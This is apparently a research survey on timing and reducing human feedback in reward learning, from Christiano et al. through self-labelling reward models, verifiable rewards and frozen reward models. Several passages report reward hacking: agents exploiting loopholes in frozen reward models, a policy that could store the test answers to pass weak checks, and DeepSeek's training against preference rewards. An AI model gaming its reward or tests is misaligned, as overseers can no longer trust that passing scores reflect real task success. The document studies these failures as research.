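Christiano and colleagues attribute this to distribution shift. As the policy changes, it reaches different situations, and a reward model trained on the old ones captures only part of the goal. A paddle that moves at random probably misses often and rarely scores, so a reward model trained on clips of its play gets clear evidence that missing is bad but little evidence that scoring is good. Suppose the reward model predicts −1 for a miss and 0 for everything else. Winning a point then earns nothing and leads to a new serve, which the agent might miss. An endless volley avoids that risk, so it maximizes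 the learned reward.

This is good evidence against collecting all the feedback before the policy has learned anything. It is weaker evidence against GUIDE, whose trainers watched the agent improve for ten minutes before they left. Nothing kept the Pong agent near its starting behaviour, which was random, whereas RoboFuME's training also kept its robots close to the demonstrations.

### When to ask a fixed number of questions

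The full system did not spread its questions evenly. For the simulated robots, Christiano and colleagues collected a quarter of the comparisons from an untrained policy, then let the rate of questions fall in proportion to

2,000,000 / (T + 2,000,000)

where T is the number of frames so far. The rate is down to half after 2 million frames and to a tenth after 18 million. They call this *label annealing*. It gives the policy a reasonable reward model from the start and still leaves some questions for the situations it reaches later.

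The Atari schedule began with 500 comparisons, and the rate of new ones fell more slowly because the formula used 5 million in place of 2 million. If a frame counts as one training step, the agent used a little over half of its 5,500 comparisons in the first fifth of training. But the reward model trained on only the latest 3,000, so that comparisons of new behaviour would carry enough weight. By the end of a full run, it no longer used the first 2,500 comparisons, including all those of the untrained policy.

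Contractors did not keep to the planned rate. One deviated from the usual schedule on the simulated Hopper robot, and the agent's progress became irregular. In Atari, 5,500 human answers often worked about as well as 3,300 from the program. Christiano and colleagues suggest that bursts of answers may have covered too narrow a range of situations, though human error and inconsistency between contractors could also explain why more human answers were needed.

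They compared their schedule only with asking for all the feedback at the start, so asking at a steady rate or mostly late in training might work as well or better. The earlier studies with a task reward don't settle this. Yu and colleagues found early advice far more useful in Pac-Man, but their schedule gave late advice little weight. In Knox and Stone's few runs, a minute of training seemed to achieve more once the agent had some experience.

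### Getting more from each answer

Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021), in *PEBBLE*, tried to make each answer go further. A beginner's clips are a poor subject for questions, because two clips of a four-legged robot twitching on the floor give a person little to choose between. Their agent therefore explores for 10,000 steps before the first question. During this time its reward is

r = log(distance from the current state to its k-th nearest neighbour)

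where the neighbours are states the agent has already visited. A state ten times as far from its neighbours as another earns 2.3 more, before rescaling. The agent learns to move in varied ways without any human help, and the person then has distinct behaviours to compare.

The questions come in sessions, and for each one the software selects the pairs whose predicted preference is closest to 50 percent. This differs slightly from selecting pairs on which the reward models disagree, because three models that all predict 50 percent agree perfectly, yet their average prediction is as uncertain as possible. Both methods beat random choice on a four-legged walking task, but neither helped on two simpler walking and running tasks.

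The reward model changes after each session, so the rewards stored with earlier experience become out of date. Suppose the agent lunged forward and fell, and the early reward model gave that step 0.8. After more comparisons, the model gives it −0.3. An off-policy learner that reuses the old record would keep learning that lunging is good. Christiano and colleagues avoided this problem by using algorithms that learn from recent behaviour and then discard it, but those algorithms need much more practice. PEBBLE keeps all its experience and recalculates every stored reward whenever the reward model changes. On the four-legged task, this relabelling greatly improved performance, and the early exploration improved it further.

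With 1,400 comparisons, PEBBLE performed as well on three locomotion tasks as its underlying algorithm did with the true reward. A new implementation of the method of Christiano and colleagues got up to 2,100 comparisons and still did worse than its own underlying algorithm did with the true reward. Robot-arm tasks needed more comparisons, with budgets of 2,500 to 10,000 for four tasks and up to 50,000 for the other two. A program made the comparisons in all these tests. A person taking three to five seconds on each would need between 70 minutes and two hours for 1,400 comparisons, and 42 to 69 hours for 50,000.

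Lee and colleagues answered the questions themselves in a test of reward hacking. A simulated two-legged robot called Walker had learned to earn the maximum score under a hand-written reward while walking on only one leg. Trained with 200 human comparisons instead, it learned to walk on both. People could see at once that using one leg was wrong, although the engineers had not thought to penalise it. The test did not include a version in which the person gave all 200 answers at the start, so it does not show how much the timing contributed.

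Asking later in training can save effort because people judge distinctions that matter to the current policy. They can reject strange ways of walking as they appear instead of having to foresee them all. They can also leave between sessions. PEBBLE's Walker experiment collected 1,400 comparisons in batches of 140, with 20,000 steps of practice between batches. Each batch would take a person about 7 to 12 minutes. The budget would run out after about 200,000 steps, and any later training would use a frozen reward model. PEBBLE therefore also switches to training without human feedback, but only after the person has seen ten successive stages of the policy.

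### The same action, a different rating

People also change how they rate an action as the agent improves. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) tested this with a virtual dog that had to walk to a yellow square without crossing green ones. Online participants rated each step on a scale from −50 (a mild electric shock) to 50 (praise and treats).

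The dog's behaviour was scripted. In the first two rounds it was bad (the dog walked through the green squares), alright (the dog avoided them but took a detour) or good (the dog took the shortest permitted route). In the third round the dog always took the detour. The table shows how people rated the first step of that round.

| Behaviour in the first two rounds | Mean rating | Median rating |
|---|---|---|
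| Bad | 9.8 | 24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

People who had seen the dog perform badly praised the same step that the others punished. In earlier studies, trainers gave less feedback as training went on, perhaps only because they got tired, but fatigue does not explain why a rating would change from positive to negative.

MacGlashan and colleagues propose that people rate an action by its *advantage*:

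A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s)

Here Q(s,a) is the action value, and V(s) is its average over the actions the policy might choose in that state. When you call a dog, it might run off (worth 0), come by a detour (5) or come straight to you (10). The ratings would change as follows.

| Stage | Chance of running off, detour, straight | Average value | Rating for detour | Rating for straight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
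| Early | 90%, 10%, 0% | 0.5 | +4.5 | +9.5 |
| Middle | 20%, 60%, 20% | 5 | 0 | +5 |
| Late | 0%, 10%, 90% | 9.5 | −4.5 | +0.5 |

A reward model that treats these ratings as a fixed standard can rank behaviors wrongly when it combines ratings from different stages of training. If it is trained on an early rating of the detour (+4.5) and a late rating of coming straight (+0.5), it will score the detour higher. Pref-GUIDE addresses this drift by comparing behaviors within short windows.

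Ratings from a single stage still rank these three actions correctly, so in this example a trainer could stop giving feedback early without harm. But the order can change when an action's value depends on what the dog can do next. Suppose a narrow plank offers a shortcut worth 12 if the dog keeps its balance and −10 if it falls. For a clumsy dog that falls four times out of five, the plank is worth −5.6 on average, so the detour is better. Once the dog falls only one time in twenty, the plank is worth 10.9 on average and is the best route. A reward model trained on ratings of the clumsy dog would keep steering the skilled dog away from the plank.

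MacGlashan and colleagues' solution, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), has no reward model. Each rating directly changes the policy, making the action more likely if the rating is positive and less likely if it is negative, and silence changes nothing. If people do rate by advantage, the policy converges to a local optimum, which no small change would improve. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) proves convergence for a variant, E-COACH, under the same kind of feedback.

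The trainer's work also decreases over time without a preset schedule. In the late stage of the example, the dog should get only +0.5 for coming straight, and 0 once it always does so. MacGlashan and colleagues see this as an advantage over separate training and working phases, because the trainer can give less feedback as the agent improves and correct it again when needed.

A trainer used COACH to teach a wheeled robot five behaviours, such as following a ball, each in under two minutes. TAMER, which predicts ratings and picks the action with the highest prediction, learned only the three simpler ones and tended to forget them. In one test of TAMER, the trainer gave many quick rewards for standing still near the ball, then taught the robot to drive towards a cylinder. With both objects present, the robot correctly stood still, and the trainer gave it a single reward. The robot then drove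 off. Suppose the quick rewards had raised the prediction for standing still to 8, while the prediction for driving was 5. A single reward of 1 pulls the prediction for standing still down towards 1, so driving soon has the higher prediction. With COACH, any praise for standing still makes the robot more likely to do it.

One of the researchers trained the robot, so a less practised trainer might have had more difficulty with either method. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) extended COACH to neural networks that learn from raw images in the game Minecraft. But the agent still learns only from live feedback, so it has no reward to practise with when the trainer is away.

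### Planning around later answers

In *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning*, Shah and colleagues argue more generally that learning the reward in one phase and acting on it in the next rules out useful questions and plans. They prefer to treat the whole task as *assistance*, in which a person knows the goal but the machine does not, and the machine can act, ask and learn in any order.

Suppose a robot must make a sandwich while its owner is on a ten-minute phone call, and it doesn't know whether the owner wants cheese or egg. The right sandwich earns 10 points, the wrong one earns 0, and each minute of delay loses 0.2 points. If the robot has to decide what the reward is before acting, it can guess and average 5 points, or wait for the call to end and earn 8. If it can plan to ask later, it can spend the ten minutes slicing bread, which it needs for either sandwich, then ask and earn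 the full 10.

When the robot asks also affects which questions are worth asking. Before it opens the fridge, it might need to know how its owner ranks 20 fillings, which make 190 possible pairs. If it opens the fridge first and finds only cheese and egg, it only needs to ask which of those two the owner prefers. De Peuter and Kaski (2022), in *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems*, cite Shah and colleagues for the point that an assistant that learns while it helps can focus on reducing the uncertainty that affects its decisions.

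People also know better what feedback to give later in training. *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist* points out that people often define rewards and record demonstrations before training begins, when they are least sure what information the agent needs. They may not even know what they want. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell et al., 2019) studies a robot that helps someone who is still learning which options they like. Methods that treat this person's early choices as settled preferences can fail.

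The difficulty is computational, because the machine has to plan over everything the person might want and every answer they might give. It also needs an accurate model of how people behave. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) describes the exact planning problem as intractable in complex environments and notes that earlier work had stayed with simple ones. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues) has since given the first provably efficient learning algorithms for a repeated version, in which the assistant sees only the person's actions. Asking for comparisons during training captures part of the benefit with much less computation, since the questions change as the policy changes, even though the policy does not plan around the answers.

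### Fresh comparisons for language models

Language models allow a more direct test, because researchers can collect the same number of comparisons before or during training. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) did this with a 9-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma model. The model wrote two responses to each of up to 200,000 prompts, and the researchers collected one choice between each pair. They compared four methods.

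| Method | Source of the responses | When training happens |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | The starting model | After all the choices are in |
| Periodic | The latest model | From scratch after every 25,600 choices |
| Online | The current model | After every 64 choices |
| Information-directed | The current model, with the most informative pair selected from 16 responses | After every 64 choices |

The three methods that collected fresh responses did much better than the offline method given the same number of choices. The information-directed method did best, and with fewer than 20,000 choices it matched the offline method's performance with 200,000.

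Part of that tenfold saving comes from choosing better questions. The information-directed method uses 100 small networks to predict which response will be chosen, and it shows the pair on which their predictions vary most. For a prompt about the sentiment of a sentence, it would ask about "positive" against "Neutral" rather than "Positive" against "Positive sentiment". The plain online method, which picks pairs at random, comes closer to isolating the effect of timing, and it also clearly beat offline collection.

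Asghari and colleagues project that a million choices with their best method would match a billion collected offline. The projection relies on curves fitted to at most 200,000 choices, so the offline curve is extended to 5,000 times that number. The tenfold figure is much more dependable because it was measured.

A reward model, rather than people, made the choices in the comparison and judged the final responses. It was based on the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on human feedback. It applied the same standard throughout, without the fatigue that can affect human raters. The results are therefore good evidence that early responses become a poor basis for training as the policy improves, but they don't show how well human raters would do the same job throughout training.

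Even with fresh feedback, earlier online methods improved for a while and then collapsed. If the reward model gives one response a 70 percent chance of beating another, the basic method gives the first a training signal of 0.7 − 0.5 = +0.2 and the second −0.2. Asghari and colleagues prevented the collapse by adding a small positive number to every signal. Adding 0.05, for example, would change these signals to +0.25 and −0.15. Lowering the learning rate or going back to an earlier model also helped, but both reduced performance.

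Another limit, identified in the theoretical paper *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (2025), is that existing online methods work well only when differences in reward are small. This may be because large differences are hard to measure from people's choices. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a person picks the worse of two responses about once in 3,000 choices when their scores differ by 8 points, and about once in 8,100 when they differ by 9. Telling the two gaps apart takes thousands of answers, and the number grows exponentially with the gap. The paper proposes an algorithm for which the data required grows only polynomially.

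Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, focus questions on the reward differences that matter most for improving the policy. In a simplified model, they prove that the total reward lost over T rounds of learning grows no faster than T^((β+1)/(β+2)), where β is a setting above zero. If β is 1, the bound grows as T^(2/3), so a thousand times as many rounds would raise it only a hundredfold.

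### The cost of keeping people available

Ji and Chen's objection to the effort of constant supervision applies most strongly to COACH. Lee and colleagues argue that methods that assume a person is always available are hard to extend to complex tasks.

Occasional comparisons are much cheaper. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 comparisons took about five hours and would cost $36 at the US minimum wage, while a day of computing to train an Atari agent cost about $25. They saw little reason to ask many fewer questions, since the computing already cost nearly as much as the labour. But contractors also had to sign up for time slots, play each game for five minutes before judging it, and wait when the server ran out of clips.

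For language models, the time raters spend waiting could matter more than the time they spend answering. If a comparison takes one minute, 20,000 comparisons take 333 hours of work and 200,000 take 3,333. An offline project can divide this work among thousands of raters and finish quickly, because no question depends on an earlier answer. The online method needs about 313 rounds of 64 comparisons to reach 20,000, with a model update after each round. With 64 raters on call, answering would take just over five hours, but all of them would also have to wait through every update, and a count of labels doesn't include that time.

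## Language models that take over the labelling from people

A language model can compare two answers within seconds of every update, so no raters have to wait for the next batch. Several research groups therefore argue that people need to supply only a small initial set of judgements, as long as a model or an automatic check can supply the rest. Most of their work concerns chatbots, whose developers usually collect human feedback before reinforcement learning begins.

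### The standard pipeline

In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, the usual method for chatbots, developers first fine-tune a language model on good answers. People then compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and the developers fit a reward model to these choices with the Bradley-Terry formula. In the last phase, the developers train the language model, now called the policy, on the reward model's scores for its new answers. *Self-Evolved Reward Learning for LLMs* (Huang, Fan and colleagues, 2025) describes the reward model as frozen during this phase, so the human work ends before the policy starts to change.

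Developers usually subtract a penalty when the policy moves away from the model it started as. For an answer y to a prompt x, the policy trains on

r(x,y) − β × ln(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))

where r is the reward model's score, π is the probability that the policy now gives to the answer, and π₀ is the probability that the starting model gave to it. Suppose an answer scores 0.8 and has become five times as likely as it was. With β at 0.2, the initial value that Huang and colleagues used, the penalty is 0.2 × 1.61 = 0.32, which leaves 0.48. The penalty does a similar job to the term that kept RoboFuME's robots close to their demonstrations. It discourages answers very different from those that people compared.

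Some developers leave out the reward model and use *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which trains the policy directly on the choices by making the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. Both methods need many comparisons. HH-RLHF, a public collection from the AI company Anthropic that is widely used in research, has about 161,000 training comparisons. Huang and colleagues estimate that each comparison costs 67 cents, so labelling a collection of that size would cost about $108,000.

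### A reward model that labels its own training data

Huang and colleagues trained a first reward model on 15 percent of the comparisons available for reward learning, then let it label the rest. Each round of their method, Self-Evolved Reward Learning, works as follows:

1. The reward model gives each answer a probability of being good.
2. The software keeps the pairs in which one answer is above 0.55 and the other below 0.45. If there are too few of these (about 600 are enough for HH-RLHF), it instead keeps pairs whose probabilities differ by more than 0.3. If there are too few of those as well, the process stops.
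3. The reward model retrains on the new pairs and those from earlier rounds, treating the answer with the higher probability as the better one.

A pair with probabilities of 0.62 and 0.41 passes the first test. A pair with 0.95 and 0.60 fails the first test because both answers count as good, but it passes the second, which therefore lets the model train on finer distinctions. After the last round, the reward model guides the policy's training in the usual way.

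The table shows how often the reward model agreed with the labels on held-out comparisons, averaged over three language models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. Random guessing would agree 50 percent of the time.

| Dataset | 15% of the labels | After self-labelling | All the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (conversations) | 57.5% | 69.0% | 69.8% |
| Summarize (summaries of online posts) | 59.0% | 67.7% | 67.8% |
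| UltraFeedback (mixed instructions) | 63.5% | 72.4% | 73.3% |
| Stack Overflow (programming questions) | 67.6% | 70.0% | 69.4% |

On average, self-labelling added 7.9 percentage points and ended within 0.3 points of full labelling. The result is most informative for the first two datasets. On Stack Overflow, the first reward models were already within two points of full labelling, so self-labelling had little room to improve them. UltraFeedback's original labels came from GPT-4 rather than people.

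The 15 percent figure also leaves out some human choices. Out of every 1,000 comparisons, Huang and colleagues used 300 to fine-tune the starting model on the answers people preferred. They reserved another 650 for reward learning, and the seed was 15 percent of those, or about 98. The method therefore relied on about 398 human choices where full labelling would use 950, a reduction of 58 percent rather than 85 percent.

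Starting with machine labels worked almost as well as starting with human ones. When Huang and colleagues had GPT-4o label the first 15 percent of HH-RLHF, the final accuracy was 67.6 percent, compared with 68.6 percent when people supplied the initial labels. The estimated cost per comparison fell from 10 cents to 0.2 cents. Using more human labels did improve accuracy. With 60 percent of the human labels, self-labelling reached 71.8 percent, compared with 70.5 percent for full labelling.

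The first round brought the largest gain, about 4.5 points on average. The second brought the smallest, and in one case accuracy fell. Huang and colleagues suggest that the model learns little from more easy pairs once it can tell good answers from bad ones. Switching to harder pairs in the third round raised accuracy again.

They also offer a proof that accuracy will not decline from round to round, under two assumptions: the first reward model is right more than half the time, and its confident labels are right more often than wrong in every later round. The second assumption is harder to rely on. A reward model that has learned to mistake length for quality can be most confident about the pairs in which a long, poor answer is compared with a short, good one. Self-labelling would then keep those pairs and strengthen the mistake.

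The reward model labelled only pairs from the existing datasets. Huang and colleagues considered letting the improved policy write new answers for the next round of labelling but found it too expensive to test. Their experiments therefore show that a model can extend a set of human labels to more data of the same kind, but not that it can label the answers of a policy that has changed during training. The online methods that Asghari and colleagues tested had the advantage of labelling such answers.

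### People who correct the labels

Huang and colleagues chose the seed at random, so some human effort went into comparisons that a machine would have got right anyway. *RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) instead has GPT-4o label every pair first, following a description of the task and a list of criteria. People then correct the labels most likely to be wrong.

To find those labels, Xu and colleagues train a reward model on all the machine's choices and calculate, for each pair,

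gap = score of the answer labelled better − score of the answer labelled worse

A large positive gap means the label fits the pattern the reward model has learned from the other pairs. A gap near zero means the model found no clear pattern in the pair, and a negative gap means the label contradicts the pattern. Sorting the pairs by gap gives a curve that drops steeply at first, flattens out in the middle and drops again at the end. The software uses the two bends as rough borders between reliable, doubtful and probably wrong labels.

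Suppose the first bend is at a gap of 3. Pairs above 3 keep their labels. Pairs below −3 contradict the pattern so strongly that the software reverses their labels. People start labelling at −3, where the machine labels are probably but not certainly wrong. The next reward model trains on the machine labels that look safest and on the human labels, each repeated four times so that the far more numerous machine labels don't outweigh them. Its scores produce a new curve, which is used to choose new pairs for people to label.

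The team ran these rounds on a random quarter of each dataset. People labelled 4 percent of that quarter per round, and the final reward model then labelled the whole dataset. In total, people labelled 6 percent of HH-RLHF and 7 percent of TL;DR, a collection of summaries. The reward model reached 89.6 percent accuracy on HH-RLHF and 88.0 percent on TL;DR, compared with 74.7 and 78.8 percent for GPT-4o.

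Xu and colleagues then trained policies on the different sets of labels with DPO. Another language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared the trained policies' answers with those of the model before this training. The table shows how often it chose the trained policies' answers.

| Source of the labels | HH-RLHF | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, with 6–7% random human labels | 52.5% | 59.8% |
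| GPT-4o, with 6–7% targeted human labels | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| Human labels only | 55.7% | 60.2% |

On HH-RLHF, machine labels alone brought no improvement. The same number of human labels helped much more when people corrected likely errors than when they labelled randomly chosen pairs. Collecting the human labels over four rounds raised accuracy by up to 4.2 points compared with collecting them all at once, because each new reward model exposed different mistakes.

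But the "human" corrections in these experiments were labels already in the datasets, which Xu and colleagues had cleaned first. They trained a reward model on all the original human labels and reversed every label that contradicted its predictions, 25 percent of the labels in HH-RLHF and 20 percent in TL;DR. So each correction drew on the full set of human labels, not just 6 or 7 percent of it. The cleaning also removed the human choices that are hardest for a reward model to predict, which probably helps explain why accuracy was near 90 percent here, while Huang and colleagues got only about 70 percent on HH-RLHF with every label.

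Xu and colleagues argue that people who label less will make fewer mistakes, so fresh labels might be as good as the study's cleaned ones. That is plausible, but this method gives people the hard pairs, on which they are also most likely to disagree. The evidence that targeted labels beat random ones is stronger, because both groups received the same kind of cleaned labels.

### How far a model gets on its own judgement

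Xu and colleagues also ran their method without human corrections, starting from the labels of the weaker GPT-4o mini. On HH-RLHF, accuracy rose from 75.0 to 75.7 percent over five rounds. With corrections, it reached 87.7 percent. On TL;DR, accuracy rose from 74.7 to 75.2 percent without corrections and to 83.7 percent with them.

This seems to conflict with the large gains that Huang and colleagues found from self-labelling, but their first reward models were right only about 57 percent of the time on HH-RLHF. The underlying language models had learned a lot about good writing that the small seed dataset had not yet brought out. The second team's reward model had probably already learned from GPT-4o mini's labels most of what it could learn without new information. If so, self-labelling helps a model apply what it already knows, but people have to supply the knowledge it lacks.

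*Self-Rewarding Language Models*, by Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), went further by using one model as both policy and judge. The team fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written examples of instructions and answers and about 1,600 examples of how to grade an answer. The model then wrote four answers to each of many new prompts and graded them from 0 to 5. The best and worst answers to each prompt formed a preference pair for DPO training. The improved model then repeated the process, so the judge improved along with the policy.

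After two rounds of this, the model's answers beat GPT-4 Turbo's in 20 percent of an automatic judge's comparisons, up from 10 percent. Its grades also agreed with human rankings in 82 percent of pairs, up from 79 percent. But its answers had more than doubled in length, and automatic judges tend to give long answers higher ratings.

Such a loop can stall when the judge gives all four answers the same grade, because there is then no best and worst to pair. It can also drift if the judge has a consistent bias. If the judge slightly favours longer answers, the longest of the four will often win, the next policy will write longer answers, and the same judge will keep favouring them. In *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), Wu, Yuan and colleagues report that gains from self-rewarding level off quickly because the training improves the answers more than the judging. They had the model grade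 its own grading as well, and after noticing the drift towards longer answers, they themselves wrote a rule that preferred the shorter of two similarly good answers.

### Answers that a program can check

For some tasks, a program can make the later judgements instead of the model. It can compare the answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution, or run code against a set of tests. The resulting task reward does not become less accurate as the policy's writing changes.

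The Chinese company DeepSeek showed in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) how much training such a reward can support. Its first model, R1-Zero, began reinforcement learning without any examples of how to reason. For each problem, the model wrote a group of answers, and a program rewarded correct results and the required format. The training signal for each answer was

(reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

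If 4 of 16 answers are correct and receive a reward of 1, while the rest receive 0, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct answer then gets a signal of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all 16 are wrong, every signal is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem, like the robot arm that never inserted its plug.

R1-Zero's score on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6 percent to over 70 percent. But its reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages, because the program checked only the result and the format. For the main model, R1, DeepSeek therefore collected a few thousand readable worked examples, partly by having people edit R1-Zero's output, and fine-tuned the model on them before reinforcement learning. These examples were meant to set the style, since R1-Zero had shown that the checkable reward could already teach the model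 to solve problems.

DeepSeek used automatic checks where it could, and reward models trained on preferences for helpfulness and harmlessness, which no program could check. It applied the preference rewards only in the last 400 of the final phase's 1,700 training steps, because longer training against them led to reward hacking. The automatically checked reward could be optimised far more before this became a problem.

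Automatic checking also relies on earlier human work, because people wrote the competition problems, the solutions and the tests. A company training a model in a field without such material would have to create it. A weak check can also fail. If the tests for a sorting program use only three lists, a policy could earn the full reward by writing a program that stores the three sorted lists.

David Silver and Richard Sutton made the broadest case for this approach in their essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They argue that high-quality human data is running out and that agents will soon learn mainly from the results of their own actions. Their example is AlphaProof, a system for proving mathematical theorems. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and then generated 100 million more, while a proof checker checked which ones were valid.

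Silver and Sutton also object that people usually give feedback without seeing the results. A rater who scores a cake recipe just by reading it has to guess how the cake would taste. An agent trained on such scores can't discover a recipe that is better than raters expect. Silver and Sutton would prefer the reward to come from what happens when somebody bakes and eats the cake.

For goals that have no single measure, the essay proposes using a small amount of human feedback to decide which measurements count. If a user wants to get fitter, the reward might combine resting heart rate, hours of sleep and daily steps. If the user later complains of exhaustion, the system could give more weight to sleep and less to steps. A handful of such comments would steer an agent that learns from thousands of measurements. This would reduce human effort but not eliminate it, because the user has to keep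 commenting for the correction to work. The essay does not test the proposal, and AlphaProof is weak evidence for it because the measure used by a proof checker never needs to change.

### Judgements that no program can check

AI research is a useful test because it includes both kinds of task. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked AI agents to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small language models, such as deception and flattery. Public benchmarks measure all ten. Each agent proposed a training method, tried it for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor, looked at the scores and tried again. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used and on models up to 4.7 times as large.

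Twenty-eight experienced researchers each had up to eight hours to develop methods for the same benchmarks, and their methods did worse than the agents' best. Starting the agents with the researchers' ideas did not measurably improve the results. However, the agents had a good automatic score to work with, and people had built the benchmarks.

The outcome changed when models had to judge research ideas without seeing any results. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research. No experiment settles that question in advance, so the benchmark uses experienced researchers' preferences as its answers.

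Even those were difficult to collect. Four researchers scored each group of proposals from 1 to 5, and at first their preferences agreed only about 53 percent of the time. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Some disagreements came from different views of a technique, others from one person misreading the text. Agreement rose to 68 percent among the judgements that researchers felt strongly about after the discussion. Baig and colleagues also required the proposals' scores to differ by at least two points, which left 92 pairs with an estimated agreement of 77 percent.

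The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the researchers' favourite in 60 percent of the pairs. Almost all the other models scored within the range that guessing could produce, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the best models at practical tasks. Baig and colleagues think that future models could close the gap.

With so few pairs, each score has a margin of error of about ten points, so the ranking of the models means little. The researchers had also discussed the proposals with a colleague before finalizing their scores, while the models judged alone. Even so, none of the models came close to 77 percent.

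A judge that is right 60 percent of the time may still be a useful source of labels. The first reward models of Huang and colleagues were about that accurate on conversations, and self-labelling raised them to nearly 70 percent. Such labels can work if their errors are mostly random, because a reward model trained on many labels averages the errors out. Fable 5's errors do not look random. It was right in 69 percent of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions. If those pairs are part of the 92, it was right in only about 4 of the other 18, where both proposals answered the same question. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that models judging such pairs give too much weight to how directly a proposal answers the question. More labels from the same judge would repeat that mistake, and a policy trained on them would learn to write proposals that restate the question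 well.

People could try to correct this with a small initial set of careful human judgements, such as the TASTE labels. This would save much effort only if what a model learned from one set of judgements carried over to other research questions. In an online discussion of *TASTE*, one of the benchmark's creators was unsure how well such learning would carry over, and suspected that models would already be much stronger if this were easy.

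## Does a reward learned early stay accurate as the agent changes?

A frozen reward model has to score behaviour that nobody has rated. People who favour ending human feedback early expect the model's errors to stay too small to matter, while Christiano and colleagues expect a changing policy to reach behaviour where the errors are large. Who is right depends on where the errors are and how much the policy changes.

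### When small errors stay harmless

Suppose the learned reward differs from the true reward by at most e, for every action in every state. Any policy then has two returns, one under each reward. They can differ by e at the first step, γe at the second, γ²e at the third and so on, which adds up to at most

e + γe + γ²e + … = e / (1 − γ)

Training looks for the policy with the highest learned return. The learned reward can overrate that policy by at most e / (1 − γ), and it can underrate the truly best policy by at most the same amount. The true return of the chosen policy therefore falls short of the best possible one by at most

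2e / (1 − γ)

*Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards* (2021) gives a bound of this kind for any two reward functions. The bound holds however long training lasts, so a reward that met the condition when the trainer stopped giving feedback would remain safe to optimise.

If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the discount factor γ is 0.98, the highest possible return is 50. An error of up to 0.01 per step in the learned reward can reduce the agent's return by at most 1, or 2 percent of that maximum. But the USB arm earns a reward of 1 only once, when the plug is in, so its return is never more than 1 and a loss of that size could be all of it. Suppose the learned reward gives 0.01 per step for hovering beside the port, where the true reward is 0. Hovering forever is then worth 0.01 / 0.02 = 0.5, while a successful insertion after 6.7 seconds is worth 0.26, so the arm learns to hover.

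### What early data leaves out

The condition covers every action, including those the early policy rarely takes. The following invented task has one step and three actions.

| Action | How often the early policy picks it | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B | 29% | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| C | 1% | 0 | 0.9 |

On the early policy's behaviour, the average error is 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.009. If the error were at most 0.009 for every action, the policy that maximises the learned reward would earn at most 0.018 less than the best policy. But training moves the policy to the action with the highest learned reward, so it ends up always picking C. C earns 0, while B would have earned 0.6. The early policy earned 0.524 on average, so training made the agent worse.

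Testing the reward model on more of the early policy's behaviour would give the same 0.009. Comparisons would also rarely reveal the mistake, because only about 2 percent of randomly drawn pairs include C. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical treatment of the subject, makes the general point that accurate predictions on the original data do not guarantee good behaviour from a policy optimised on those predictions.

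A guarantee also needs information about coverage. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) bounds the loss by a measure of the distance between the two rewards, multiplied by a constant K. K must be large enough that the best policy for either reward takes no step more than K times as often as it appears in the data. In the example, the optimised policy always picks C, which makes up 1 percent of the data, so K is 100. Multiplying the average error of 0.009 by 100 gives 0.9, which is the model's actual error on C. If the early policy had never picked C, no K would be large enough, and there would be no guarantee from the data.

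### New agents trained on frozen rewards

In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) tested frozen reward models on nine games. They first trained agents and reward models together, using expert demonstrations and up to 6,800 comparisons. The first 500 comparisons came at the start and the rest during training. In most runs, a program that knew the game score made the comparisons. For each game, they then froze the reward model from the most successful run and used it to train a new agent from scratch.

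New agents trained with a finished reward model never did significantly better than agents trained alongside it, even though a fixed reward should be easier to learn from than a changing one. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agents did much worse. They found loopholes that raised the learned reward while the game score collapsed.

These reward models had learned from every stage of training, so early data alone cannot explain the failures, though it could explain those in the early-only test by Christiano and colleagues. But the comparisons covered only one agent's behavior, and a new agent could behave differently. When people or programs kept giving feedback during training, they could rate clips lower as soon as the agent began exploiting a loophole in them. Ibarz and colleagues found persistent reward hacking only when the reward model was frozen, although scores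 dropped temporarily in some of the other runs.

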